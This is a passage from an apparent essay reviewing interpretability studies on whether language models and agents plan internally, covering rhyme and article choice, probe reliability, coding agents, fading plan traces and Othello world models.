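Other researchers have looked for planning on a smaller scale, in how a language model writes a sentence. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that both causes it to write that word and shapes the words that come before. They argue that being able to predict a model's future words from its internal activity isn't enough. For example, if a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can easily predict the next few numbers even though the model isn't planning.

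In one of their tasks, models completed sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The largest of the five Qwen-3 models they examined, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always wrote "a". The researchers found activity inside the models that represented "accountant" before the article was written. Removing this activity made "an" less likely, and strengthening it fivefold corrected many failures, even in some of the smaller models. That meets both conditions, but the plan extends only one word beyond the article.

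Rhymes require more foresight. Jack Lindsey and colleagues had earlier studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Hanna and Ameisen describe how a representation of "rabbit" controlled the last word of the second line and helped the model write the words leading up to it. In the larger Qwen models, changing the rhyme sound at the end of the first line often changed the last word of the second, but the words before it suited the new rhyme no better than the original ones had. These models seem to keep track of the required sound and find a suitable word when they reach the end of the line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise found that a small model, Gemma-2-2B, improvised on the rhyming task.

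Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, showed that a probe can detect what looks like a plan even when the model doesn't use it. In all three of the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested, a probe could predict a couplet's coming rhyme from activity at the break between its two lines. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time. In the other two, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, it had almost no effect, because they still relied on the last word of the first line.

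### From a line of verse to hours of work

A long task needs plans that last for hundreds or thousands of actions, and there is much less evidence of internal planning at that length. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested how well probes could predict the next eight tokens while a model wrote out its reasoning. The probes were clearly less accurate for tokens further ahead. The models showed longer foresight only on tasks with a regular structure, such as deciding whether a count is odd or even, which may be closer to continuing a simple pattern like 0, 2, 4, 6 than to planning.

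Studies of coding agents come closest to testing realistic long tasks. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) examined agents that edit and test real software over dozens of steps. Probes of the model's activity recovered properties of the current program and of versions the agent had not yet written, which suggests that the activity contains some information about where the work is heading. But most of a program survives each edit, so a good description of the current version already predicts a lot about later ones. The result is evidence of foresight only to the extent that the probes predict later versions better than such a description does.

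Traces of a plan may also fade quickly from the network's activity. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) studied agents that received a plan and then carried out 80 simulated household tasks. By one measure, this trace was four times weaker at the second action than at the first. The drop was similar for plans of three or four actions and for plans of six to eight.

An agent can still follow a plan that has faded in this way, because the text remains in its input and the agent can reread it before each action. On a task that takes hours, much of the planning is probably in the agent's written reasoning, notes and to-do lists. Someone who examined only the network's activity at a single step would miss most of it. Relying on written plans is no reason to call the agent a skill bundle, since people also write down plans too long to remember.

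Written plans are easier to test than internal ones because researchers can edit them, just as they can edit an agent's stored memories. If the agent's actions don't change to match the edited plan, written plans may be an unreliable guide to its actions, as written reasoning can be to its motives.

### When a plan comes from heuristics

A plan that controls behaviour can still come from a skill bundle. A chess player can follow a memorized ten-move opening without ever having compared it with alternatives. An agent could likewise recall a standard plan for fixing software and follow it step by step. Finding the plan, and even showing that it causes the actions, doesn't reveal how the agent arrived at it. The Sokoban network is a stronger case because researchers saw alternative plans form and disappear, and saw the network make plans for unfamiliar levels.

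A model can also represent a situation accurately and still choose its actions by heuristics. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on sequences of moves from the board game Othello and found that all seven had learned the layout of the board. They compared the models' internal representations directly, partly because probes can pick up misleading correlations. But according to an analysis cited by Nikankin and colleagues, a similar Othello network finds legal moves by combining many heuristics.

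The choice of probe also affects the answer. In one setting on the grids, a linear probe identified 39% of squares, while a more flexible one identified 76%. A researcher who tried only the linear probe might have concluded that the model had no usable map. But a very flexible probe might compute the answer itself from partial information, and so appear to find a plan that the model never made. Arghal and colleagues checked for this by comparing plan probes of different sizes. The largest did not consistently do better, which suggests that the probes weren't solving the grids themselves.

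It is also uncertain how far results from small networks apply to large ones. The Sokoban network has separate activations for each square of the board, so researchers knew where to look for a plan and what its parts should be. A language model has no such layout for a task like "repair this software", where the parts of a plan could be files, tests or a user's likely objections. Hanna and Ameisen found that models in the same family used different mechanisms to plan one word ahead and to plan a rhyme. They expect models to acquire planning piece by piece, as the models get larger and as training rewards it. If so, a language-model agent may plan like an optimizer in one part of a task and follow learned responses in another.
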